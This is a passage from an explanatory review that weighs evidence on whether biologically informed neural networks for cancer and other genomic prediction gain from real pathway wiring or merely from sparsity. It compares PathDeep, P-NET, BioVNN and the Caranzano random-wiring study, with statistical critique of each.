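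To find the important pathways, the team used a label-permutation test:

1. Take the most accurate network on one of the 20 splits, and calculate how much each pathway's average index differs between cancer and normal samples.
2. Shuffle the cancer and normal labels, train PathDeep on the shuffled labels, and calculate the same differences. Do this 1,000 times.
3. For each pathway, subtract the average shuffled difference from the real one and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled differences.
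4. Convert the result to a p-value, and correct for having tested 674 pathways.

This selected 42 of the 674 pathways. The two highest-ranked were for G-protein-coupled receptors, a large family of cell-surface receptors. A network with only the 42 pathways had an average accuracy of 0.9914 (about 82 errors), compared with 0.9935 (about 62 errors) with all 674.

The test shows that the indices of these pathways differ by more than they would with meaningless labels. It doesn't show that the network needs these pathways, and the corrected p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. The value for the second pathway was about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but a thousand shuffles can't directly demonstrate a probability much below one in a thousand. Smaller values depend on the assumption that the shuffled differences follow a normal distribution even in its far tails. Also, only one network was trained with the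 real labels, and different starting weights might have produced a different list of pathways.

### PathDeep's accuracy and its random-link control

PathDeep had the highest average accuracy of the methods that Park and colleagues compared. The error counts here follow from the accuracies:

| Model | Average accuracy | Errors in 9,566 samples |
|---|---|---|
| PathDeep | 0.9928 | 69 |
| Support vector machine | 0.9925 | 72 |
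| XGBoost | 0.9921 | 76 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.9905 | 91 |
| Random forest | 0.9895 | 100 |

PathDeep classified about three more samples correctly than the support vector machine. The team reports a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for this difference and for PathDeep's lead over a dense network. A p-value this small means only that the tiny gap was consistent over many training runs, all of which drew on the same 19,131 samples. The team had also chosen Reactome from 15 databases partly because it gave the best test accuracy, and that choice could easily account for a lead of three samples.

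Park and colleagues tested randomised wiring. For each of 15 collections of gene sets from MSigDB, they trained one network with the real links and 100 networks with the same total number of links between random genes and pathways. They measured how many standard deviations the real network's accuracy was from the random networks' average, and converted this to a p-value, the probability of so large an advantage if real links were no better than random ones. They concluded that the biological relationships had contributed to PathDeep's performance.

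Their p-values don't support that conclusion, because none of the 15 databases had one below the usual threshold of 0.05. Reactome had the lowest at 0.0519, the next lowest was 0.112, and the other 13 ranged from 0.157 to 0.458.

Reactome's p-value of 0.0519 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is the smallest of 15. If the wiring made no difference, each p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that all 15 exceeded 0.0519 would then be 0.9481¹⁵, or about 0.45, if the tests were independent. The smallest would therefore be 0.0519 or lower about 55% of the time.

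One pattern in the results does favour biology. All 15 p-values are below 0.5, which should mean that every real network did better than the average of its random counterparts. If the tests were independent and the wiring made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 32,768, but the tests share the same samples and some of the collections overlap. The pattern might even come from the calculation. Park and colleagues describe it only as a one-sample z-test, and if they took each p-value from the nearer tail of the normal distribution, it would be below 0.5 whichever network did better.

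Even a real advantage might not come from biology. The random networks kept the total number of links but spread them roughly evenly across units, whereas real pathways range from a handful of genes to many hundreds. A mixture of large and small units may predict better regardless of which genes they contain.

The task is also too easy to reveal much about wiring. Guessing "cancer" every time would be right 57% of the time, but 57 random genes, 1% of the input, were enough for 95% accuracy. When so many genes distinguish cancer from normal tissue, almost any grouping of them will work. Some of the signal may not come from cancer. GTEx collected only non-cancerous tissue, whereas TCGA and TARGET collected mostly tumours, so a network could do quite well by recognising which project had processed a sample. Caranzano and colleagues wanted to include PathDeep in their comparison of biological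 and random wiring, but the public code comes with only a toy dataset.

### P-NET

P-NET is better evidence for this view, because its task is harder and its dataset is closer to the size the argument is about. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used P-NET to distinguish primary prostate tumours from metastatic ones that no longer respond to hormone-blocking treatment. They had DNA data from 1,013 patients, 333 of them with the resistant form.

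P-NET has three inputs for each gene, recording mutations, extra copies and deletions, which feed a single unit for that gene. The gene units feed five hard-masked layers of Reactome pathways. As in DCell, the hidden layers also get a direct training signal, in this case through an output unit after each layer. The final prediction is the average of these outputs. Errors in the later layers count for more in the training loss, because those layers have fewer weights and are harder to fit.

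The masks leave P-NET with about 71,000 weights, while a dense network with the same units would have more than 270 million. But 71,000 is still nearly 90 weights for every patient in the training set, so the masks can reduce the risk of overfitting without removing it.

On 204 test patients, P-NET had an AUC of 0.93, an AUPRC of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.83. Elmarakeby and colleagues report that it outperformed logistic regression, decision trees, and linear and non-linear support vector machines. The accuracy is less remarkable than the AUPRC, because always predicting "primary" would give an accuracy of 0.67, whereas the chance level for AUPRC is about 0.33.

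The experiment most relevant to this view compared P-NET with a dense network that had the same number of weights, using training sets of 100 to 811 patients. P-NET had a higher average AUC at every size, and the difference was statistically significant up to 500 patients (p = 0.004 with 155 patients, for example). This pattern is expected if biological wiring helps, because a helpful assumption should matter most when there is little data to replace it.

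However, this comparison puts the dense network at a severe disadvantage that has nothing to do with biology. P-NET has 27,687 inputs, so an ordinary dense network with three units in its first hidden layer would already need 83,000 weights. A dense network limited to 71,000 can therefore have at most two units in that layer, and all its information about a tumour must pass through them. Elmarakeby and colleagues also tested a much larger network, with P-NET's number of units and 14 million weights, and it too did worse than P-NET, so the narrow first layer is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But both comparisons are between a sparse network and a denser one, and the paper reports no control with randomised wiring.

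Pedersen and colleagues supplied one two years later. They first reproduced the published results with both the original code and their own version. Then they shuffled the masks, which kept the number of connections but removed their biological meaning, and trained 30 networks with each kind of wiring. The shuffled networks had a significantly lower AUPRC, and the team concluded that the Reactome connections are important to P-NET's accuracy. This is much better evidence than PathDeep's single network per database, but the test set had only 102 patients. Caranzano and colleagues later found no significant difference, with an average AUC of 0.899 for the real wiring and 0.887 to 0.896 for three randomised versions.

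The detail of the hierarchy seems to matter less. When Pedersen and colleagues reduced the hidden layers step by step from six to two, performance hardly changed, so any gain P-NET gets from Reactome apparently doesn't depend on having five levels of pathways.

### P-NET on new patients

Elmarakeby and colleagues also tested P-NET on two cohorts from other studies. It correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours in one and 80% of the metastatic tumours in the other. Always giving the same answer would score 100% on one cohort and 0% on the other, so P-NET had clearly learned something that applies to other patients. However, Elmarakeby and colleagues give these rates only for P-NET, so we can't tell whether a dense or random network would have done worse.

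Among patients with primary tumours, those whom P-NET wrongly classed as resistant were more likely to have a biochemical recurrence, in which a blood test suggests that the cancer has returned after treatment (p = 0.00008). The network may have detected primary tumours that already resembled aggressive ones.

A later test was less encouraging. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PR-NET*, trained P-NET on the same 1,013 patients and applied it to other prostate cancer cohorts. Its AUC averaged 0.68 and its recall 0.5, so it missed half of the resistant cancers. They ranked the inputs by importance, kept only 46 of 9,229 gene loci, and retrained the network. On the new cohorts, the retrained network's AUC averaged 0.73 and its recall 0.72.

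Several of the researchers work for a biotechnology company, and PR-NET is their own model. The comparison also put P-NET at a disadvantage. The new cohorts were sequenced with a panel of selected cancer genes, and Li and colleagues filled in missing values with zeros, so P-NET lacked most of the inputs it had trained on. Still, their result suggests a limit to the argument. Over 60% of the loci had an importance score of exactly zero in the trained P-NET. Following Reactome had left many irrelevant genes in the network, and choosing genes by their usefulness for this disease removed them more effectively. *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, a later paper from P-NET's own group, uses simulations to study how such networks perform under different conditions.

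### The laboratory follow-up of *MDM4*

P-NET is well known partly because its designers followed up one of its results in the laboratory. They ranked the genes with DeepLIFT, the post-hoc method mentioned earlier, which compares each unit's activity in a sample with a reference level and divides the resulting change in the output among the units of a layer. Elmarakeby and colleagues added up these scores over the test patients and reduced the scores of genes and pathways with exceptionally many connections, which would otherwise tend to rank too high.

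Several genes near the top were familiar from earlier prostate cancer research, including *AR*, *PTEN*, *RB1* and *TP53*. Others were less expected, and the team followed up one of them, *MDM4*. Its protein blocks p53, the product of *TP53* and one of the cell's main defences against cancer. There were three lines of evidence:

- In an earlier experiment that had made prostate cancer cells overproduce 17,255 different gene products one at a time, extra *MDM4* was associated with resistance to enzalutamide, a drug for advanced prostate cancer.
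- When the team disabled *MDM4* with CRISPR gene editing in four prostate cancer cell lines, the number of living cells after 12 days was about 50–80% lower than in controls.
- RO-5963, a drug that inhibits MDM4 and the related protein MDM2, worked better against cells with normal *TP53* than against cells with a mutated copy. This makes sense, because freeing p53 helps only if p53 still works.

These experiments show that *MDM4* matters to prostate cancer cells. They are weaker evidence for the network, since the team didn't test low-ranked genes in the same way to see how often they would also produce a result. P-NET also wasn't strictly necessary to find the gene, since a simple count for each gene would have shown that extra copies of *MDM4* were far more common in resistant tumours than in primary ones (p < 0.00001). P-NET contributed by picking *MDM4* out of thousands of genes and placing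 it in a group of p53-related pathways that also ranked highly.

The finding hasn't yet led to a treatment. *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, a recent review, still calls *MDM4* a potential target. According to another review, *Molecularly Targeted Therapies in Oncology*, the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved any MDM2 inhibitor for cancer. *TP53 Deficiency in the Natural History of Prostate Cancer* notes that few studies have tested p53 as a target in prostate cancer.

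### BioVNN

In *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies*, Lin and Lichtarge (2021) also compared their network, BioVNN, with a dense network and a random one. Their evidence for an advantage over random wiring is much stronger than PathDeep's. They built BioVNN to predict which genes a given cancer depends on. These genes, called dependencies, are possible drug targets. Laboratories find dependencies by disabling genes one at a time in cancer cells grown in a dish, which is too slow and expensive to do for every patient.

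The data came from DepMap, a public project that has done this for hundreds of cell lines. Lin and Lichtarge used 609 cell lines and 683 genes that drugs might be able to target. They left out genes that nearly all cell lines need or that almost none need, because these are too easy to predict.

BioVNN predicts whether a cell line depends on a given gene. Its inputs are the cell line's expression of 9,488 genes and a list of 683 entries, all 0 except for a 1 marking the gene in question. Pairing 609 cell lines with these 683 genes gives about 416,000 training and test examples. The network has 1,425 Reactome pathways in 13 hidden layers. As in DCell, each pathway is a group of at least ten neurons, with more for large pathways, and each group is also trained to predict the answer by itself, with the same factor of 0.3 in the training loss.

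BioVNN uses Reactome to choose its inputs as well as its connections. For each gene in question, Lin and Lichtarge set the expression of most other genes to zero and kept about a hundred that share a pathway with it, starting with the smallest pathways.

The dense network had the same number of layers and neurons, but 193 times as many parameters. The random one had BioVNN's architecture with shuffled links, both from genes to pathways and between pathways. These are the results of a five-fold cross-validation, in which the test cell lines were always new to the network:

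| Network | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| BioVNN | 0.883 | 0.754 |
| Dense network | 0.879 | 0.740 |
| Random gene groups | 0.845 | 0.688 |

BioVNN's lead over the dense network is small, and Lin and Lichtarge call it marginal, but BioVNN learned faster, with a third fewer passes through the training data. Its lead over the random network is much larger, and its performance fell gradually as Lin and Lichtarge randomised more of the connections.

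The ranking of the three networks fits poorly with the usual argument about overfitting. If excess parameters were the main problem, the random network should have beaten the dense one, because it was as sparse as BioVNN, but it did considerably worse. In this task, sparse wiring hurt performance unless it followed biology, and biological wiring roughly offset the harm. The dense network performed well despite having 193 times as many parameters, perhaps because it had so many examples. Many of its weights ended up close to zero. Lin and Lichtarge also sorted its input genes into 826 groups with similar weights and found that 353 of these groups overlapped significantly with a Reactome pathway. The dense network seems to have learned part of the biological grouping by itself, although the filter may have helped by always presenting genes from the same pathways together.

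The filter also complicates the comparison with random wiring. In BioVNN, the marker for the gene in question and the expression of its pathway partners feed into the same early units, whereas shuffling the links spreads them across unrelated units. The random network's worse performance may therefore be partly due to a mismatch between its wiring and its filtered inputs. With unfiltered inputs, a random network might have come closer to BioVNN's performance.

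The kind of input may also explain why wiring mattered here but apparently not in PathDeep. Expression readings from different genes share much of the same information, so a random group of genes usually includes some that can stand in for the missing ones. A marker for a single disabled gene has no substitute, and the network can use it only through the units it connects to. DCell, which also predicts the effect of disabling genes, likewise failed when its hierarchy was rearranged.

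### BioVNN on later data

Lin and Lichtarge then tested the trained networks on 142 cell lines that DepMap added in a later release. This is a more realistic test than cross-validation, because laboratory methods and data processing can change between releases. They had five trained networks of each kind, one from each round of cross-validation.

On new data, BioVNN again outperformed the random networks in both AUC and AUPRC, with a p-value just under 0.008. That is the lowest value the test can give with five networks on each side, and it means every BioVNN network scored higher than every random one. BioVNN's lead over the dense networks was not statistically significant (p > 0.09), so there is little sign that biological wiring generalised better than a dense network.

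They also examined whether the pathway units could explain the predictions. For 74% of the genes they analysed, the pathways that contain the gene differed more between dependent and non-dependent cell lines than other pathways did. This result is much less surprising given the filter, which removes most of the input to pathways that don't contain the gene. A second check used information that the network never had, Reactome's records of which genes take part in the same biochemical reaction, a closer relationship than sharing a pathway. In 132 of 1,618 combinations of gene and pathway, the gene's reaction partners had significantly more weight than the pathway's other members. One example is *NFKB1*, a gene involved in inflammation. This is some evidence that the weights reflect real biology, but it covers only 8% of the combinations.

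Wiring may not be the best way to use biological knowledge for this task. Gervits and Sharan (2022), in *Predicting genetic interactions, cell line dependencies and drug sensitivities*, built a model that learns from a graph of genes and cell lines. The graph's connections come from experimental data, and GO is used only to describe each gene. On the same 609 cell lines and 683 genes, the model's AUC and AUPRC were higher than those published for BioVNN.

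### Newer studies with few samples

BioVNN had hundreds of thousands of examples, so it is a poor test of the claim about scarce data. Two studies from 2026 are better tests. Kontolati and colleagues used DNA to predict when maize plants flower, training on only a fifth of their 693 maize lines. In most comparisons, their network ranked the plants better than GBLUP, the standard linear method in plant breeding, though not consistently in every subpopulation. However, GBLUP differs from the network in much more than wiring, and the team derived the network's connections from statistical patterns in gene expression data, not from a curated database.

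Their other experiment used simulated plants, so they knew the true pathways exactly. A network wired according to those pathways had a much lower error than conventional neural networks. This shows that correct wiring can improve prediction a great deal, but with a real disease, nobody knows how closely the database matches the true pathways.

Vashishath, Beaver and colleagues (2026), in *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline*, compared wirings on real patients. Their network, HINN, predicts scores on four cognitive tests from blood samples. Its masked layers run from DNA variants to chemical marks on nearby DNA, then to gene expression, and finally to GO terms and KEGG pathways. The data cover 452 people, 316 for training and 136 for testing. The team replaced the biological connections with shuffled ones in one version and full ones in another. On two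 of the four tests, both changes clearly increased the average squared error. On the other two, the shuffled version came close to the original.

Some of the altered networks, however, had a slightly lower average absolute error than HINN on three of the four tests. Vashishath and colleagues suggest that biological connections mainly prevent large mistakes, which count for more when errors are squared. That may be right, but in a test group of 136, a few people with unusual scores could also produce this pattern. The ten runs behind each average don't rule this out, because they used different random seeds but the same 136 people.

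## The view that sparse wiring matters and biology does not

Other researchers accept that a masked network may predict better than a dense one but doubt that biology is the reason. They expect a network with few connections to overfit less regardless of which connections it keeps, so a random mask should work about as well as one based on Reactome. The random controls for PathDeep, P-NET and BioVNN gave conflicting results, and each tested only one design.

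Caranzano and colleagues took 15 published networks and replaced the biological links in each with random ones. None of the networks predicted significantly better with the real links than with the random ones, and three predicted significantly worse.

This view rests on the theory that many functions have "compositional sparsity", meaning that they break down into simpler functions that each depend on only a few inputs. A network whose units have few inputs suits such functions and should generalise better. A pathway mask gives every unit few inputs, but so does a random mask with the same number of connections.

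### How to randomise the wiring

The control starts from the mask M, which has one row per pathway and one column per gene. Caranzano and colleagues replace it with a random mask M′ that has the same row totals:

Σᵢ M′ⱼᵢ = Σᵢ Mⱼᵢ for every pathway j

Every pathway unit keeps its number of genes but gets different ones, and all masks that meet this condition are equally likely. In the toy network from the first section, one possible result is:

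```
        gene:            1    2    3    4
M   sugar breakdown    [ 1    1    0    0 ]
    fat breakdown      [ 0    1    1    0 ]

M'  sugar breakdown    [ 0    0    1    1 ]
    fat breakdown      [ 1    0    0    1 ]
```

Each row still has two ones, but gene 2 has gone from two terms to none, and gene 4, which had no annotation, now feeds both. So the shuffle can change how connections are spread across genes as well as the biology. In PASNet, a network that predicts whether patients will survive for a long or a short time, the average gene belongs to 6.5 pathways and the median gene to 4, because a few hub genes belong to very many. A shuffle of this kind would remove the hubs and leave almost every gene in between 1 and 14 pathways.

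A stricter method swaps pairs of links. It might replace "gene 1 to sugar breakdown" and "gene 3 to fat breakdown" with "gene 1 to fat breakdown" and "gene 3 to sugar breakdown". Every gene then keeps its number of pathways, and every pathway its number of genes. (In a network this small, the swap merely exchanges the two names, but a real network has vastly more possibilities.)

The looser shuffle is a bigger problem for researchers who report an advantage for biology than for Caranzano and colleagues. If the real wiring does better than random wiring, its hubs may be the reason. But if random wiring does equally well without the hubs, neither the hubs nor the biology can have helped much, unless one helped about as much as the other hurt.

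A weak control can make biological wiring appear to have an advantage. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained a model of the fly's visual system, wired according to a map of its real neurons, to detect the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps its error was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for a randomly wired network. But both networks had started from weights that suited the real wiring. When Dhiman gave both the same random starting weights, the difference in error shrank to 0.002. The network with real wiring still had slightly lower activity, but that difference disappeared once each neuron in the random network had its original number of connections. Dhiman stopped training after five or ten steps, so the study provides little evidence about fully trained networks.

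A weak control can also hide an advantage. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, simulated foraging animals with brains based on the fly's. Two standard shuffles sent over 10% of the smell neurons' output directly to groups that control movement, compared with 0.012% in the real wiring. In the final test, the animals with these direct connections did better than those with the real wiring. The average difference nearly vanished when Park shuffled only the interior and kept the sensory and motor connections unchanged. In a gene network, a shuffle that connects previously excluded genes, as happened to gene 4, could have a similar effect.

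### Fifteen networks with real and random links

Caranzano and colleagues listed 20 published designs. Two had no usable code, and three, including PathDeep, lacked the necessary data. They ran each of the remaining 15 networks 20 times with real links and 20 times with random ones. Each run used a new random split of the samples, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

They compared the scores with two statistical tests. The paired Wilcoxon test checks whether the differences between real and random wiring on each split tend to go in one direction. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the two sets of scores have different distributions. The random networks used the training settings that the original designers or Caranzano and colleagues had chosen for the real networks, which if anything favoured the real wiring.

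These are the average results for eight of the networks, with standard deviations. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the network explains.

| Network | What it predicts | Score | Real wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Resistant prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 ± 0.021 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 ± 0.067 | 0.608 ± 0.065 |
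| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.693 ± 0.067 | 0.687 ± 0.060 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 ± 0.062 | 0.974 ± 0.064 |
| BINN | Phenotype, from protein levels | Accuracy | 0.944 ± 0.023 | 0.937 and 0.958 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 ± 0.007 | 0.806 ± 0.007 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | Concordance index | 0.632 ± 0.081 | 0.645 ± 0.086 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 ± 0.088 | 0.897 ± 0.090 |

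Caranzano and colleagues shuffled P-NET's two kinds of links separately and together. Its AUC was 0.896 when they shuffled only the links from genes to pathways, 0.887 when they shuffled only the links between pathways, and 0.892 when they shuffled both.

Random wiring did significantly better in the last three networks in the table, but none of these gains is very impressive. PathDNN's is probably the most reliable, because it had nearly 199,000 samples, but the gain is only half a percentage point of explained variation. DeepKEGG's score is an average over six cancers, and most of the gain comes from bladder cancer, where the AUC rose from 0.951 to 0.973. In the other five, the two versions were within 0.01 of each other.

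MPVNN covers a single pathway, PI3K-Akt, and its score is an average over ten cancers. Random wiring did better than the pathway's real wiring in six of them, worse in three and the same in one. Some of the differences were large. In colorectal cancer the concordance index was 0.651 with real wiring and 0.746 with random wiring, but in liver cancer it was 0.710 with real wiring and 0.598 with random. The wiring evidently did matter here, though not in a consistent direction. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that any change to such a small network can have a large effect.

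A single random wiring might also be unusually good by luck. To check this, the team drew 30 new random wirings for each of five networks (PINNet, BINN, DeepKEGG, PathCNN and PASNet) and ran each wiring 20 times. For each network, the original random wiring was typical of the 30. The team didn't run this check for MPVNN or PathDNN, so luck could still explain part of those two results.

### How sparse a network should be

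Even if the connections in a biological mask were arbitrary, the mask might still be useful as long as it had the right number of them. The masks are very sparse. In most of the networks, the mask between genes and pathways removes 97–99% of the possible connections, and in P-NET it removes 99.8%. DeepKEGG is an exception, removing only roughly 60–67% of the possible links from microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes).

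Caranzano and colleagues tested this on the same five networks, using random masks that removed between 60% and 99% of connections and no longer kept each pathway unit's original number of genes. The biological level of sparsity was significantly worse than the best alternative for BINN and DeepKEGG (p ≤ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷) and not significantly different from it for the other three networks.

This comparison is a little unfair to the biological level, because the team picked the best alternative by its test score, and the best of several scores is partly luck. They acknowledge that anyone choosing a level for actual use should do so with separate validation data. They recommend that designers tune sparsity like any other setting rather than accept the level the database imposes.

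Networks that keep only some of their biological links give this view some support. Selby and colleagues describe ParsVNN, which prunes redundant parts from DrugCell, a relative of DCell that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs. The pruned network was more accurate than DrugCell, with up to 90% fewer genes. The database apparently supplied far more links than was best for that task.

The sweep does less to support the title of the study by Caranzano and colleagues, *Sparsity is All You Need*. That claim requires sparse networks to beat dense ones, but the published results only compare sparse networks with each other. The team mentions a comparison with a fully connected network in its methods but reports no scores for it. For three of the five networks, the biological sparsity level did no worse than the best level tested between 60% and 99%, so the exact amount of sparsity doesn't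 seem to have mattered much either. In BioVNN's own control, a sparse random network did worse than a dense one. The evidence that random links can replace biological ones is therefore better than the evidence that sparsity improves prediction.

### Strong predictors and known disease genes

A few very informative genes might also make the task so easy that any wiring works. Pathways might then become useful only once those genes are removed, because a cell often has several genes that can do a similar job. Caranzano and colleagues used a statistical test to find the features that best separated the classes, removed them in stages, and compared the two kinds of wiring after each stage. Performance fell, but the difference between real and random wiring was never significant.

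They also checked whether the networks relied on the same genes:

- In PINNet, genes that a database links to Alzheimer's disease had significantly higher importance scores than other genes, whether the wiring was real or random (p < 0.001 in both cases).
- In DeepKEGG, the 100 most important features included 21 known tumour-related ones with real wiring and 20 with random wiring.
- In PASNet, the rank correlation between the two importance lists was 0.4, and in BINN it was 0.56. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship.

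Caranzano and colleagues conclude that pathway wiring offers no clear advantage in interpretability, so a researcher looking for disease genes could get much the same list from a randomly wired network.

The DeepKEGG result supports this fairly well, although the 21 and 20 features may not be the same. The correlations are harder to judge. A correlation of 0.4 leaves a lot of disagreement, but it might be no higher between two copies of PASNet with the same real wiring and different starting weights. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to the wiring.

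More importantly, all of these checks concern input genes, which keep their names in any network, and even a dense network can rank them. But randomising the wiring makes the hidden units' names meaningless. In the shuffled toy network, the unit labelled "sugar breakdown" takes in genes 3 and 4, neither of which has anything to do with sugar. Even if that unit had a high importance score, a biologist could learn nothing about sugar from it. Caranzano and colleagues recognise this problem in PathCNN, whose explanations consist of whole pathways. They left it out of the comparison because the pathways in its random version no longer correspond to real ones.

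A random network can match a biological one in accuracy and in the genes it picks out without being equally interpretable, because it has no meaningful pathway units. Randomising the wiring can't show whether the units in the biological network represent the terms or pathways they are named after.

*Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden units of P-NET with those of an equally sparse random network. The researchers, who are from P-NET's own group, trained each network several times and divided each hidden unit's average importance score by its standard deviation across the runs. Some P-NET units were consistently important, especially in the layers with the most specific pathways, whereas importance in the random network was spread more evenly and was less consistent. This would be an advantage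 of biological wiring even where accuracy is equal, but the comparison is fair only if the random network kept the same connections in every run. If each run drew new ones, a given unit would have different genes each time, and there would be no reason to expect its importance to be stable.

### Why real pathways might not help

Caranzano and colleagues offer several explanations for their results, none of which they tested. Annotations are incomplete, so a mask may exclude important genes. Databases are static, whereas pathways change with the state of the cell and the course of a disease. Human gene regulation may be so complex and non-linear that a list of pathway members captures little of it. The team suggests repeating the test in bacteria, which have simpler regulation, and with networks of protein interactions, which cover more genes. They also suggest that hidden units may mix several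 unrelated signals.

Incomplete coverage can't be the whole explanation. It could explain why a biological network performs worse than a dense one that uses every gene. But when the real and random networks take in the same annotated genes, both lack the same genes. Incomplete coverage would favour the random network only if the shuffle connected genes that the real mask had left out. Missing or wrong links between the included genes and pathways are a more plausible cause, because they would weaken only the real wiring.

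The kind of data may also matter. Twelve of the 15 networks use gene expression, where a random group of genes can often substitute for a real pathway, as may have happened in PathDeep. If so, the tie is due less to faults in the databases than to how little the grouping of genes matters for expression data.

### Whether a tie proves that wiring doesn't matter

A non-significant difference between two networks doesn't prove that they perform equally well, because the test may have been too weak to find a difference. To show that they do, researchers would need an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter and then show that the whole range of plausible differences is smaller than that. Park reported the fly results this way, with a limit of 0.10 fitness units in either direction. Caranzano and colleagues didn't set a limit.

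Their published averages allow a rough version of the test for P-NET. The real wiring had an AUC 0.012 higher than the version with shuffled links between pathways. If the 20 splits were independent, the 90% interval would run from about 0 to 0.024. That rules out a large benefit from those links but not a gain of 0.02, which some designers would want. The interval is approximate because the splits reuse the same patients and the calculation ignores the pairing of the scores.

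Some of the other tasks could hardly have revealed a difference. PINNet's average AUC of 0.974 leaves little room for improvement, and its unmasked branch takes in every gene, so information can bypass the shuffled links. PASNet's AUC of 0.6 is not far above chance, and if neither version has learned much, they will score about the same. BINN has 197 samples, so each test set has about 39, and the gap of 0.014 between its real wiring and its better random version is about half a sample.

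Cox-PASNet, which predicts cancer survival, scored 0.672 with both kinds of wiring, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. That spread looks oddly small, because scores on test sets of about a hundred patients should vary much more from split to split. Perhaps the runs shared a test set, in which case the spread reflects only differences in training.

Still, weak tests can't easily explain the overall pattern. If real wiring gave all 15 networks a small advantage, it should have come out slightly ahead in most of them, even if each test was too weak to confirm the difference. It had the higher average in only four. Random wiring was ahead in seven, two were tied, and in BINN and Pathformer the result depended on which links the researchers shuffled.

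The result is less certain for other designs. Most of the networks in the study use Reactome or KEGG, and only PINNet uses GO terms, in combination with KEGG. The study doesn't include Deep GONet or DCell. None of its networks predicts what happens when a particular gene stops working, which is the kind of task where BioVNN and DCell gave the strongest evidence for biological wiring.

### Conflicting results for P-NET

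Three teams have compared P-NET with random wiring on the same prostate cancer task. Pedersen and colleagues found a significant advantage for P-NET's Reactome wiring, while Caranzano and colleagues found none. In ten-fold cross-validation, Glettig and colleagues got a median AUC of 0.91 for P-NET and above 0.85 for every other model. They describe P-NET as the best, but also say that it performed similarly to the random network and the traditional methods.

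The first two studies differ mainly in what they varied. Pedersen and colleagues varied only the starting weights, so their result means that the real wiring was reliably better on one set of test patients. A few patients whom Reactome's wiring happens to classify well could produce that result in every network. Caranzano and colleagues also varied the patients, which comes closer to testing whether the real wiring would do better on the next group of patients, as a hospital would want to know.

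The two studies also used different scores. Pedersen and colleagues compared AUPRC, which depends more on how well the network ranks the resistant cancers near the top, while Caranzano and colleagues compared AUC. Real wiring could improve one score more than the other. But 20 splits give better evidence than one about whether Reactome generally makes P-NET more accurate, and any advantage in AUC is probably no more than 0.01 or 0.02.

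### Newer results that favour real links

Several studies from 2026 found that real biological links worked better than random ones, in some cases by a wide margin. The largest gains come from graph neural networks, which treat genes or proteins as points in a graph and pass information along the links between them. These networks have no hidden units named after pathways.

Xue, Mostafa and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph modulated Deep Learning for Limited-Sample Clinical Data Analysis*, represent each patient as a graph of genes. The links come from WikiPathways, another pathway database. The team tested two random controls, one that kept only the total number of links and a stricter one that also kept each gene's number of links. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each control lost:

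| Task | Accuracy with real links | Loss, same total number of links | Loss, same number of links per gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer from RNA in blood | 89.2% | 16.2 | 21.6 |
| Identifying one of 32 cancer types | 92.4% | 24.2 | 15.3 |
| Localised or metastatic prostate cancer | about 98% | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that pathway links help most when the signal is weak or the classes are hard to separate. In the prostate task, expression alone separates the patients so well that the links hardly matter.

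The size of these gains is uncertain. The team saved the version of each network that performed best on the held-out samples, then used the same samples to measure its accuracy. The accuracies in the blood task exactly match 33, 27 and 25 correct answers out of 37, which suggests a very small test set, although a multiple of 37 would also fit. Oddly, the stricter control did worse than the looser one in that task, even though the stricter control preserves more of the real structure. When the team used the blood samples to distinguish types of cancer, both random versions appear to have labelled every patient with the most common type, which looks more like a failure to train than a fair measure of what random links can do.

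Graph networks may also depend more on correct links than masked networks do. In a masked layer every connection has its own weight, so training can reduce the weight of a misleading one. Many graph networks apply the same weights to all links, so training can't weaken a misleading link individually. A large drop in a graph network's accuracy with random links therefore doesn't imply a similar drop in P-NET or PASNet.

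The same caution applies to *Finetuning Foundation Models for Temporal Clinical Transcriptomics Data* (2026), which describes a graph network based on protein interactions. The network predicted the expression of hidden genes from the rest. Real interactions gave a better fit than the same number of random ones in all four datasets, and in one, R² was 0.72 with real links and 0.16 with random ones. But this task directly tests whether linked genes have related expression, whereas a disease classifier can succeed without that information as long as enough informative genes reach the output. The control also matched only the total number of links, so highly connected genes may account for some of the gap.

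Among networks with named units, the main recent result in favour of biology is HINN's advantage over shuffled wiring on two of its four cognitive tests. Vashishath and colleagues also removed all the biological links between layers, leaving only some unmasked side branches to carry information from one layer to the next. On the two cognitive tests where shuffling made little difference, removing the links made little difference either, so neither biology nor sparse wiring of any kind seems to have contributed much there. The team used one-sided significance tests, which can detect whether HINN had a lower error than an altered version, but not whether it had a higher one.

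Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, kept the real links, added false ones, and examined how training affected each kind. Their network, LEMBAS, simulates how signals from outside a cell reach the proteins that switch genes on and off, and each connection represents an interaction between two molecules. They added 100 random connections to each network while preserving the overall pattern of hubs. They then trained 50 networks in each of nine conditions, which combined three datasets with a weak, medium or strong penalty on large weights.

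The false connections ended up with smaller weights than the real ones in seven of the nine conditions. Training should have treated both alike if the real links were no more useful than random ones. The two exceptions were in the larger of the two experimental datasets, under the weak and medium penalties, and the medium penalty gave the best predictions for that dataset. The effect was strongest in simulated data, where the team knew that every original link was correct.

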